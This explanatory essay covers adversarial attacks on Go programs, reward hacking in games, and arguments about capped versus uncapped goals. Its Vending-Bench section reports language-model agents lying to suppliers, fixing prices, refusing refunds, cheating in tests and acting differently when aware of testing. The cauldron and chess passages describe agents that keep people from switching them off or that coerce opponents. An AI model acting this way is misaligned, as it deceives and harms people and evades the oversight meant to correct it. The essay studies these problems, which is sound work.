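
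| Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | none (network alone) | 99.9% |
| Early pass, with a costlier search by the attacker | 8 | 88% |
| Ring capture | none (network alone) | 100% |
| Ring capture | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring capture | 1 million | 82% |
| Ring capture | 10 million | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. With 4,096 simulations per move, it is much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each.

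A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling all the empty points next to it (its liberties). The ring attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, then surrounds those surrounding stones from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time. For most of the game, though, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances was a better guide than the point counts that misled spectators, but KataGo's estimate is wrong in these games.

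In a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested an explanation. The network may have learned to judge a group by following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as safe.

The attack looks bizarre, but the result is a normal win by capture. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker beat KataGo's network by 106.5 to 137.5 points. The attacker got no extra payoff for winning by more; the margins were large because the captured ring was big. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

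### The early-pass win and the scoring rules

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. People then agree on which stones are dead (unable to escape capture if play went on) and remove them before counting. Programs usually skip this step and use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which every stone still on the board counts as alive. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

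The early-pass attacker secures territory in one corner and scatters a few hopeless stones through the areas KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. The attacker's corner counts in full because it contains no KataGo stones, while much of the empty space in KataGo's larger areas counts for nobody because of the stray stones. The version of the rules that Wang and colleagues used does remove stray stones from areas that would stay safe even if their owner passed forever, but KataGo stopped before making its areas that secure. The attacker therefore wins under these rules, although two people would remove the stray stones and agree that KataGo had won.

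This game was sealed and its payoff was capped, yet the attacker still reached the top score through a degenerate kind of win. Because of the cap, that win scored the same as an ordinary one, so this is not quite edge instantiation. The attacker arrived at the degenerate win because it was much easier to learn. Beating KataGo at normal Go would have taken an enormous amount of training, while the early-pass attack took 0.13 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

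The outcome is extreme only in a weak sense. The final board itself is not strange, and Wang and colleagues accept that a person might well pass in the same position. The scoring is odd, because it gives the win to the player with one corner, which is not what people mean by winning at Go.

Some people who saw these games objected that KataGo had passed because it was following human conventions, so the researchers had beaten it by scoring the game under different rules from the ones it was playing by. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was set to play by the same rules they used for scoring. It receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained on this version at least as often as on any other. They had also turned off its optional features for human-style play, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems over.

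That reply settles whether the loss was fair to KataGo, but not the simpler objection that the attacker won only because of the scoring rules and would have lost under the rules people use. The objection is correct, but it supports the argument about capped payoffs more than it weakens it. A program can only maximize winning as someone has defined it, and the definition here differed from what players mean by winning.

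The difference was not a careless mistake either. Morandin and colleagues explain that Tromp-Taylor and Chinese scoring agree on who is winning any unfinished position, provided both players continue correctly until no useful moves remain. The two can disagree only when the players stop early, and the paper describes the Tromp-Taylor result in that case as "typically not correct". Programs such as SAI seldom ran into the problem because the losing side nearly always resigned. The definition of a win was right for almost every game anybody had a reason to finish, and it became a problem when researchers trained a program to win by any legal move.

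A better reservation is that the attack works only if KataGo stops playing too early. KataGo could have played on, captured the stray stones and won under either kind of scoring. When it searched with just eight simulations per move, the attacker won only 15 percent of games, unless the attacker used a search that simulated KataGo's own search and took much more compute. So the case shows that training can find degenerate solutions to a capped goal in a sealed game, but it gives no reason to think that games between stronger players would end this way more often.

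### Defenses up to 2026

Wang and colleagues easily blocked the early pass by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its completely secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule can hurt KataGo in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, because the right choice there may be to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to play and lost by 25.5. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs.

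No such rule can stop the ring attack, because the winner is not in dispute and KataGo's error is in how it evaluates the position. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. By the following May, a new KataGo using only 32 simulations per move won all 50 games against the original attacker. After further training against this new version, the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

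Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense in later versions of KataGo, as well as two other defenses, and beat all three. Against the KataGo of May 2024, a newly trained ring attacker won 56 percent of games even at 65,536 simulations. A different attack on the version from December 2023 won 91 percent at 512 simulations, where KataGo is still superhuman. This second attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating an earlier board stops it from taking one back. Like the early pass, the attack depends on a rule that hardly ever matters, though players who use the rule would accept the win.

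For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations. The defense did make attacks harder to scale up, since the same attacker won only 4 percent at 4,096 simulations. The last defense replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer program still lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attacker at 65,536 simulations, so the older type of network cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

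*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines the two types. In a test based on 24 games, the network cut the original ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But that attack was already known, and Tseng and colleagues found known attacks easy to defend against. Their defenses failed only against newly trained attacks.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. KataGo switched to a transformer design in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights.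 The announcement gives no results against trained attackers, and given the earlier transformer's losses, the new design may still be vulnerable.

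## Games with no limit on the score: a boat race, an arcade game and a simulated shop

Even when a Go program plays for points, the size of the board limits its score. Many video games, including the Atari game Video Pinball, have no such limit. Hitting another target or killing another enemy always adds points, so a program trained on the score can always gain by continuing, and only the length of play limits the total. The program still can't affect anything outside the game, because it acts only through the joystick.

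### The boat race

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race motorboats around a course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), described what happened when OpenAI trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program toward actions that have brought it reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced, so it had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

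The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it returned just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it did not finish the race. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

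Each action was ordinary, since every player turns the boat and hits targets. The policy was atypical because hardly anybody would do this in the same lagoon for the whole game. The end state was also far from what people intend when they enter a boat race. A beginner might fail to finish too, but wouldn't get a record score.

Some invented figures show how much the advantage of circling over racing depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose a normal race takes 120 seconds, earns 1,000 points from targets along the way, and then ends the game. Suppose also that the boat can reach the lagoon at once and earn 10 points a second by circling there for as long as the game lasts.

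| Time limit | Points for finishing the race | Points for circling throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 36,000 |

The boat does the same thing in every row and never finishes the race, so only the time limit changes its score. The first row happens to match OpenAI's 20 percent, but the same behavior could have produced a score 36 times the normal one if the game had lasted an hour. The score is therefore a poor measure of how far the program had strayed from racing.

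A small change to the figures would change how the game ends. If a race took 90 seconds, racing would earn about 11 points a second and circling still only 10. The best plan would then be to circle until 90 seconds remained and race to the finish. With a ten-minute limit, that plan would earn 5,100 points in the lagoon and 1,000 on the course, 100 more than circling throughout. A program that searched well enough to find this plan would finish the race with about six times the normal score. When the score has no limit, a program always has a reason to keep adding points, but how the game ends depends on exactly what earns them.

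DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which makes a goal easier to learn by adding rewards for steps toward it. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners they did. A shaping reward doesn't change the best policy if it is "potential-based". The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as the boat's distance along the course. In the simplest version, the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the final Φ minus the initial one. A boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing in total, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. In this example, the total shaping reward is also capped at the length of the course, which is what every boat that finishes earns.

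Clark and Amodei also proposed training the program to imitate people. It would then probably have tried to finish the race, since nearly all human players do. They thought a very small amount of human feedback on the program's games might also have stopped the circling.

### The arcade game

In Q*bert, an arcade game from the 1980s, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their color and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained programs on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a very simple method from the 1970s. It starts with a neural network whose 1.7 million parameters are random. In each round, the method makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score alone and moves the network toward a weighted average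 of the top 50. A game could last at most 25,000 steps of four video frames each, or a little under half an hour.

In one of the three training runs on Q*bert, the program found a bug. It completes the first level and then jumps between platforms in a seemingly random order. The platforms start to blink, the game does not advance to the second level, and the program quickly gains points, reaching close to a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

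The trick was also unreliable. When the researchers tested the finished network in 30 games that differed only in their opening moments, 22 had low scores. The average was 263,242, but no game scored near that, since the other eight must have scored well over 900,000 points each. The networks from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A rival algorithm reached 12,775 at best in three runs. So the bug yielded more than fifty times as many points as anything else the researchers' programs found in the game.

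The same method found another solution that needed no bug and looks much more like the boat's. The program collects some points, then waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The program loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for a new one, so it keeps repeating the cycle and never completes the level.

Open-ended scoring did not always produce such inventive play. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scored far more than random play, and the search rarely found anything better. In Pong, where a match ends once a player has 21 points, the best networks won every point and could do no better. To reach extreme scores, a program needs both an unbounded score and a good enough search, and in Q*bert it also needed a programming error.

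### Extreme scores and extreme end states

The boat race was extreme in its final state *s*, while the Q*bert game was extreme mostly in its payoff u(*s*). The boat scored only moderately more than people do, yet it ended the game in a lagoon, without having completed the course. The Q*bert program scored more than any ordinary player would in half an hour, but the rest of its final state was unremarkable, with a completed first level and some blinking platforms. The score counter is part of the game's state, so one can call this an extreme outcome too, but it would please a player who cared only about points and give others little reason to object.

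The difference matters to anyone who judges programs by their results. A Q*bert score near a million is strange enough to prompt an investigation. A boat that scores 20 percent above the human average looks like a good racer, and OpenAI had put CoastRunners in its benchmark to find good racers. The problem is obvious to anyone who watches the game, but not to someone who sees only the score. A monitor that flagged only wildly abnormal scores would catch the Q*bert bug, which harmed nothing, but would not detect the boat's behavior.

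### The simulated shop

Each of these programs learned a single game by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of boats or races. The most capable agents now are language models, which receive their goal in words and have learned about what people want by training on a vast amount of text. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests such agents by having them run a business.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine in a simulated San Francisco and has a year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in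 a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Under the instructions, the model is "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The score has no upper limit, although demand from the simulated customers must limit sales in practice.

Early models struggled to keep the business going. The original *Vending-Bench* paper (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that its orders had arrived when they had not. Unable to stock the machine, it announced by email that it was closing the business, then sent an emergency complaint when the fees continued. This behavior was atypical for a shopkeeper, but it resulted from a mistake and earned nothing.

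By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average final balance of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Both balances are more than 30 times the starting $500, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the leading balance. The models are not yet strong optimizers on this task, and their scores are not extreme.

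The models' behavior has attracted more attention than their profits. The table shows final balances from the single-player version and the behavior Andon Labs reported for each model, partly in that version and partly in the Arena, where several models run machines at the same location. Most of the information comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
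|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

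Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 met this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The competitor matched the false figure.

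In the Arena, the models can email each other, trade and send money. They know their rivals are AI systems but not which ones, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. *Andon Labs*, a web page on the company's tests of Claude, reports that the instructions for at least one model also included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which competed there in July 2026 against Opus 5 and Kimi K3, proposed that all three sell drinks for at least $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Each bottle cost $1.50, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit to undercut both rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such truces over all its runs. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate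 the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved toward similar arrangements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another model that planned to turn a competitor into a customer dependent on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Much of this conduct is bad but not atypical, and nearly everything in the table would be familiar to a dishonest shopkeeper. People have long invented rival offers when they bargain, and human sellers fix prices often enough that laws are needed to prohibit it. Some models may be unusual in how regularly they do these things. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs. Measuring how unusual that is would require a group of people to run the same shop under the same instructions, including the instruction that only the bank balance counts.

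The outcomes are more ordinary than the means. After a year, the simulated city has a profitable vending machine, some deceived suppliers and some customers still waiting for refunds. The lack of refunds comes closest to an extreme outcome. Refunds cost money, and the final balance does not measure customer satisfaction, so a model that maximizes the balance has a reason to drive refunds toward zero unless refusing them reduces sales. Opus 5 paid almost no refunds, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about ignored attributes, but the amounts were tiny.

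It is also unclear how much the misconduct contributed to the profits. GPT-6 Astra did not lie and earned more than all the dishonest models in the table, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Comparing whole models can't isolate the effect of misconduct because the models differ in many other ways. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending benchmark, points out more generally that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds. The soda deal is better evidence, though only a single case, because the lie obtained a price that an honest request had not.

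Andon Labs has since run a test in the real world, again with no limit on the score. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the rules barred the models from contacting strangers to sell to them and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, so doing nothing would have scored better than any of them. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales in total and lost about $203 each. The unlimited payoff produced nothing extreme here because none of the models found a way to make a profit in 77 hours.

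### Only faults in the scoring?

A skeptic can object that these results came from badly made games. The million points in Q*bert came from a programming error and would disappear if someone fixed it. The boat could circle only because the targets in the lagoon kept reappearing. Neither program could have known what people wanted, whereas a more capable agent would understand that the goal of a race is to finish.

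The simulated shop has a further weakness as evidence. A model may believe that the customers are imaginary, and how it treats them is then weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed small orders, paid 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628, although Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

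People choose a proxy that looks sound in the cases they have seen, which are mostly ordinary play. In the invented version of CoastRunners, racing earns about 8.3 points a second, drifting earns nothing, and circling earns 10. A player who races 60 percent of the time and drifts for the rest gets 5 points a second, and one who races 90 percent of the time gets 7.5. Among players who only race and drift, the score ranks everyone exactly by how much of the course they cover. OpenAI could have checked a thousand such games and found a perfect match. As with Tromp-Taylor scoring in Go, the mismatch appears only in unusual play, in this case when a player starts circling, which people who want to win a race have no reason to try.

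*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that even careful designers face this problem. It calls a pair of payoff functions, a proxy and the one people care about, hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the other. If an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, every pair is hackable unless one of the functions is constant or the two rank all policies in the same order. In the boat race, for example, the boat's average score is a weighted sum of the shares of time it spends racing, drifting and circling, and its progress is a sum of the same shares with different weights. Moving time from drifting to racing raises both sums, but moving time from racing to circling raises the score and lowers the progress. Only a proxy with equivalent weights would rule out every such move.

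The theorem guarantees that a disagreement exists somewhere, but not that it is large or that it occurs at the policy with the highest score. When a race takes 90 seconds, the best-scoring boat finishes it, even though the score is a hackable proxy. So the skeptic is right that how much damage is done depends on the game, and one bug in Q*bert doesn't show how often other games have bugs that give such high scores.

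Teaching an agent the goal instead of writing it down may not solve the problem either. Clark and Amodei considered letting a program infer a common-sense goal from many similar games, but warned that it could infer the wrong one. A program trained on racing games where leaving the road carries a small penalty might conclude that doing so is never serious.

More capable models still exploit faulty scoring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in a set of tests built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

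## Filling a cauldron: why a capped goal can still reward extreme measures

A capped payoff looks like a good remedy for the boat's behavior. If CoastRunners had given one point for finishing the race and none for anything else, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing, and every way of finishing would have scored the same. Chess and Go also have capped payoffs, since a win counts the same however strange the moves, and nearly all their results are ordinary.

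Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment about filling a cauldron, from the same encyclopedia entry as the molecular smiley faces. It is based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods.

### From 99.9 to 99.99 percent

Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. In the simplest version, the payoff rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four and the agent floods the workshop. The designer then caps the payoff, making it 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 if it doesn't, so a flood can no longer score more than a full cauldron.

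But the agent cannot be certain of success. It might break down, or someone might take water out. Say that pouring in four buckets and shutting down works 99.9 percent of the time. The agent could instead build copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, which would work 99.99 percent of the time. The expected payoffs are

four buckets: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

copies: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.9999

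An agent that maximizes its expected payoff builds the copies, even though the gain is tiny. In 10,000 attempts, the four buckets would fail ten times and the copies once. Any gain is enough for the agent, because its payoff doesn't count the wet floor or the materials used to make the copies.

The cap limits the payoff of a final state to 1, and four buckets of water are enough to reach it. But the agent chooses between plans by their average payoff, which is 1 only if the plan cannot fail. Outside a sealed game, hardly any plan is certain to succeed, so the agent can nearly always gain a little more by making success more likely. AlphaGo made the same kind of trade when it gave up points for a slightly better chance of winning. AlphaGo had only points to give up, whereas the agent in the workshop can use anything within its reach to improve its chances.

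The extreme outcome arises differently here than with the smiley faces, where a search for the best state would find a universe full of tiny smiles because it scores higher than a world of happy people. A full cauldron scores the same whether or not the room is flooded. The agent prefers the copies only because they are more reliable, and the flood is a side effect.

The argument therefore holds only if the drastic plan is still more reliable once its own risks are counted. A flood might bring people running to switch everything off and drain the cauldron. If *q* is the chance of that, the copies succeed with probability (1 − *q*) × 0.9999, which is below 0.999 if *q* is more than about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100. An agent that people can easily stop has a good reason not to flood the workshop, but if it could keep people out, it would have a reason to do so, because their interference is one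 of the ways the cauldron might end up empty.

### Giving the agent a reason to stop

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for its efforts. Imagine that each safeguard it adds, such as a copy standing by with a bucket, cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth. If that chance is now *f*, the next safeguard gains 0.9 × *f*. An agent that pays a cost *c* for each safeguard adds another only while

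0.9 × *f* > *c*

Starting from a failure chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent stops at these points:

| Cost of each safeguard | Safeguards added | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.000000001 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0 | never stops | approaches zero |

Making the penalty for each safeguard a thousand times smaller adds only three more safeguards, because each one gains much less than the one before. The cap usefully limits what the agent will give up for extra safety to 0.001 points in total, because perfect certainty would be worth only that much more than the four buckets. If the agent instead earned one point per bucket of water and lost 0.001 points for each bucket it poured, it would keep pouring for as long as there was water.

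This limit rises as the ordinary plan becomes less reliable, so the incentive to take drastic measures is greatest when the task is hard. If four buckets succeeded only half the time, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.5 to make sure of success, and a penalty that had prevented the flood before might no longer be large enough.

A penalty also has to track what people care about, and a penalty on effort doesn't always do that. Leaving a tap running takes less effort than carrying four buckets, and it keeps the cauldron full if somebody takes water out, so the penalty would push the agent toward flooding the workshop. Yudkowsky instead considers limiting the agent to moving 50 kilograms of material. Carrying four buckets fits within that limit, but so does building a small machine that builds more machines, which then flood the workshop without the first agent moving anything else.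 After the designer rules out one extreme plan, the best remaining plan may be another extreme one.

Penalizing the agent for its impact on the world is more direct, and in the original example a penalty of more than 0.0009 for a flood would be enough. But it is hard to define impact so that it covers every possible disaster without listing them all. Yudkowsky called this an open problem and knew of no formula that captured the intuitive meaning. He also noted that some perverse solutions have little impact. An agent could pour four thimblefuls into the cauldron and count each thimble as a bucket, which would barely change the world but would not fill the cauldron.

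### Plans that are good enough

Another repair is to let the agent accept any plan whose expected payoff is at least 0.999, instead of requiring the best plan. Such an agent is called a satisficer, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough.

The four buckets pass this test, but so do the copies, with 0.9999. The threshold doesn't rank plans that pass, so the choice depends on how the agent comes up with them. If it considers the four buckets first, the outcome is fine. But Yudkowsky points out that an earlier stage of its thinking may have its own ranking. For instance, a component that suggests plans might minimize its use of disk space and so propose the flood, which the satisficer would then accept. A satisficer might also delegate the task to a new agent that maximizes, since that is likely to clear the threshold.

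This claim is weaker than the one about maximizers, because a satisficer may choose the copies but doesn't have to, even if they are more reliable. A component that saved disk space might well favor the four buckets, because the instructions for carrying them are short. Yudkowsky also has to assume that some stage in a capable agent will usually favor drastic plans. He thinks this can easily happen by accident, but the entry only describes ways it could happen and gives no evidence of how often it would.

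The threshold can also be too high. If carrying four buckets fills the cauldron only 99 percent of the time, because the apprentice may knock it over, a threshold of 0.999 rules out this ordinary plan but still allows the plan that makes copies. Choosing a safe threshold requires knowing in advance how well ordinary methods work. Quantilizers avoid part of this difficulty by starting from what people would do.

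### Why chess also needs a seal

The same arithmetic applies to chess. Suppose a program beats a grandmaster in 99 percent of games by playing good moves. If it could also drug the grandmaster, winning the remaining 1 percent that way would be worth as much to it as gaining 1 percent from a better opening. If it instead drew nearly every game against an equally strong opponent, at half a point each, cheating could gain it almost another half point per game. The strongest player gains the least by cheating, but a pure maximizer would cheat for any gain, however small.

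Stockfish can't do any of this, so it looks for that last fraction of a percent on the board. The grandmaster is safe because of this inability, since the cap only means that Stockfish doesn't need to win by more.

Raemon's LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* led to a long argument about how far the lesson of chess extends. LessWrong is a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The post reconstructs a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about a point Yudkowsky had been trying to explain to another researcher, Richard Ngo.

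Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans would fail. Most of the rest involve gaining resources and power, which help with almost anything, and rely on some process that chooses actions by their consequences. Such a process is fairly simple to specify, but human values are complicated, so very few of these plans gain power in a way that people would accept. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from searching for a plan that works, no matter who does it. Even an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, could answer with a disastrous plan.

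Wentworth's argument doesn't require a maximizer, because it is about what most workable plans have in common, whereas the cauldron example is about an agent that always takes the most reliable plan. If he is right, a satisficer that picked at random from the workable plans would usually pick a dangerous one. But no real system picks evenly from all possible plans. A language model trained on human writing will suggest some kinds of plan far more often than others, so Wentworth would also have to show that its suggestions become dangerous as the task gets harder.

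Raemon's imaginary optimist proposes to read the oracle's plans and reject the bad ones. Commenters disagreed about whether this could work if good plans are extremely rare. One pointed out that each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes only about 33. A program that had learned to imitate human judgments could supply those bits. Another replied that if people needed ten hours to judge each plan, they would never see a good one for the program to learn from. The first commenter answered that people can compare two failures and say which is closer to success, which is how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a solution can be easy to recognize and still hard to find, as with codes that are easy to check but hard to reverse.

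### From a grandmaster to the galaxy

Ngo answered Wentworth by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and asking whether the argument still held.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA, solve the alignment problem | Open |
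| Take over the galaxy | Granted for the sake of argument |

The argument has the same structure in every row, so whether it works must depend on the task. Ngo wanted to know what makes curing cancer different from chess. People need a lot of initiative and planning to cure a disease, but they are also poorly suited to abstract thinking, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. Machines with less initiative than people might also beat them at medicine.

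When Ngo wrote this, chess was the only task on the list that a program could do, so he had no working system to test his other guesses against. These included his guess about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* suggested that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard and isolated, and building a billion-dollar company is hard and deeply involved with the world. A reply asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, but nobody gave a figure. Another commenter said that even the company might be safe if a specialized program could earn the money on the stock market, but thought that outwitting competitors in an established industry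 with a real product would take a dangerous system.

Other commenters argued that chess is also a dangerous task for a strong enough optimizer. One imagined an arbitrarily powerful system that has to beat a grandmaster. As in the cauldron example, the system might take extreme measures to make success more likely, such as gathering computing power to rule out mistakes, armoring its servers so that nobody could switch it off, and drugging its opponent.

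Martin Randall gave an example in which an oracle with no physical powers uses a single sentence to influence a game from outside it. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to win has to allow for the chance that its user will blunder or fall ill, so it might tell the user to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes that the oracle knows about an affair and tries to lose gracefully.

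Garrett Baker doubted that penalizing the oracle for thinking would help. With a large penalty, the oracle saves thinking by handing the task to another agent, and with a small one, it finds a way to win and then adds measures to make sure the grandmaster plays badly. Baker thought chess programs were safe because people can describe their whole environment and say exactly what counts as success. Once a system can reason about a larger world, its designers have to specify a goal for that world or verify each plan before anyone acts on it.

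Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be dangerous, but he was asking how much initiative the *first* AI able to do a given task would need. If that system could do useful work without being much good at gaining power, people might use it to make later systems safe. He compared this to watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans hadn't, because their intelligence is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that AI could have the opposite strengths. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that intelligence and initiative are closely linked, since evolution had selected humans strongly for initiative.

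Soares raised a different objection to the idea that an oracle could be safe because it only makes plans. Nobody can write down a full plan for a chess game, since it would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves. An oracle would have to provide either a program that chooses moves during the game or the next move each time it is given a new position. Either way, people would have to trust something that makes decisions as events unfold. A side discussion considered whether a beginner could beat world champion Magnus Carlsen by memorizing lines from a perfect chess book. One commenter chose an opening with especially predictable replies and found only about a 20 percent chance that the game would follow it for six moves.

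Ngo needs to identify a task that is valuable enough to matter and that some system can do before it becomes good at gaining power. Yudkowsky and Wentworth need to show that no such task exists, not just that an unlimited optimizer would be dangerous.

### Considering only legal moves

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer deep, discusses ways to keep the advantages of a sealed environment when an agent acts in the wider world. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI safety arguments against utility-maximizing agents are flawed, study finds*, the post argues that designers can limit the actions an agent considers, or give it preferences about its own actions as well as about material results.

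A chess program already works within such a limit and is still far stronger than any human. For the cauldron, the designer could provide only three actions: carry a bucket, pour it out, and shut down. The agent would then choose the plan that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. The restriction would cause one extra failure in about 1,100 attempts, which most workshop owners would readily accept.

Preferences about actions work differently, because the agent could still build copies but would gain nothing by it. The payoff now depends on the action *a* as well as the final state *s*:

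u(*a*, *s*) = 1 if the cauldron is full and the agent took only approved actions, and 0 otherwise

The copies score 0 however reliably they fill the cauldron, because building them is not an approved action. An agent with this payoff is still a maximizer in the mathematical sense.

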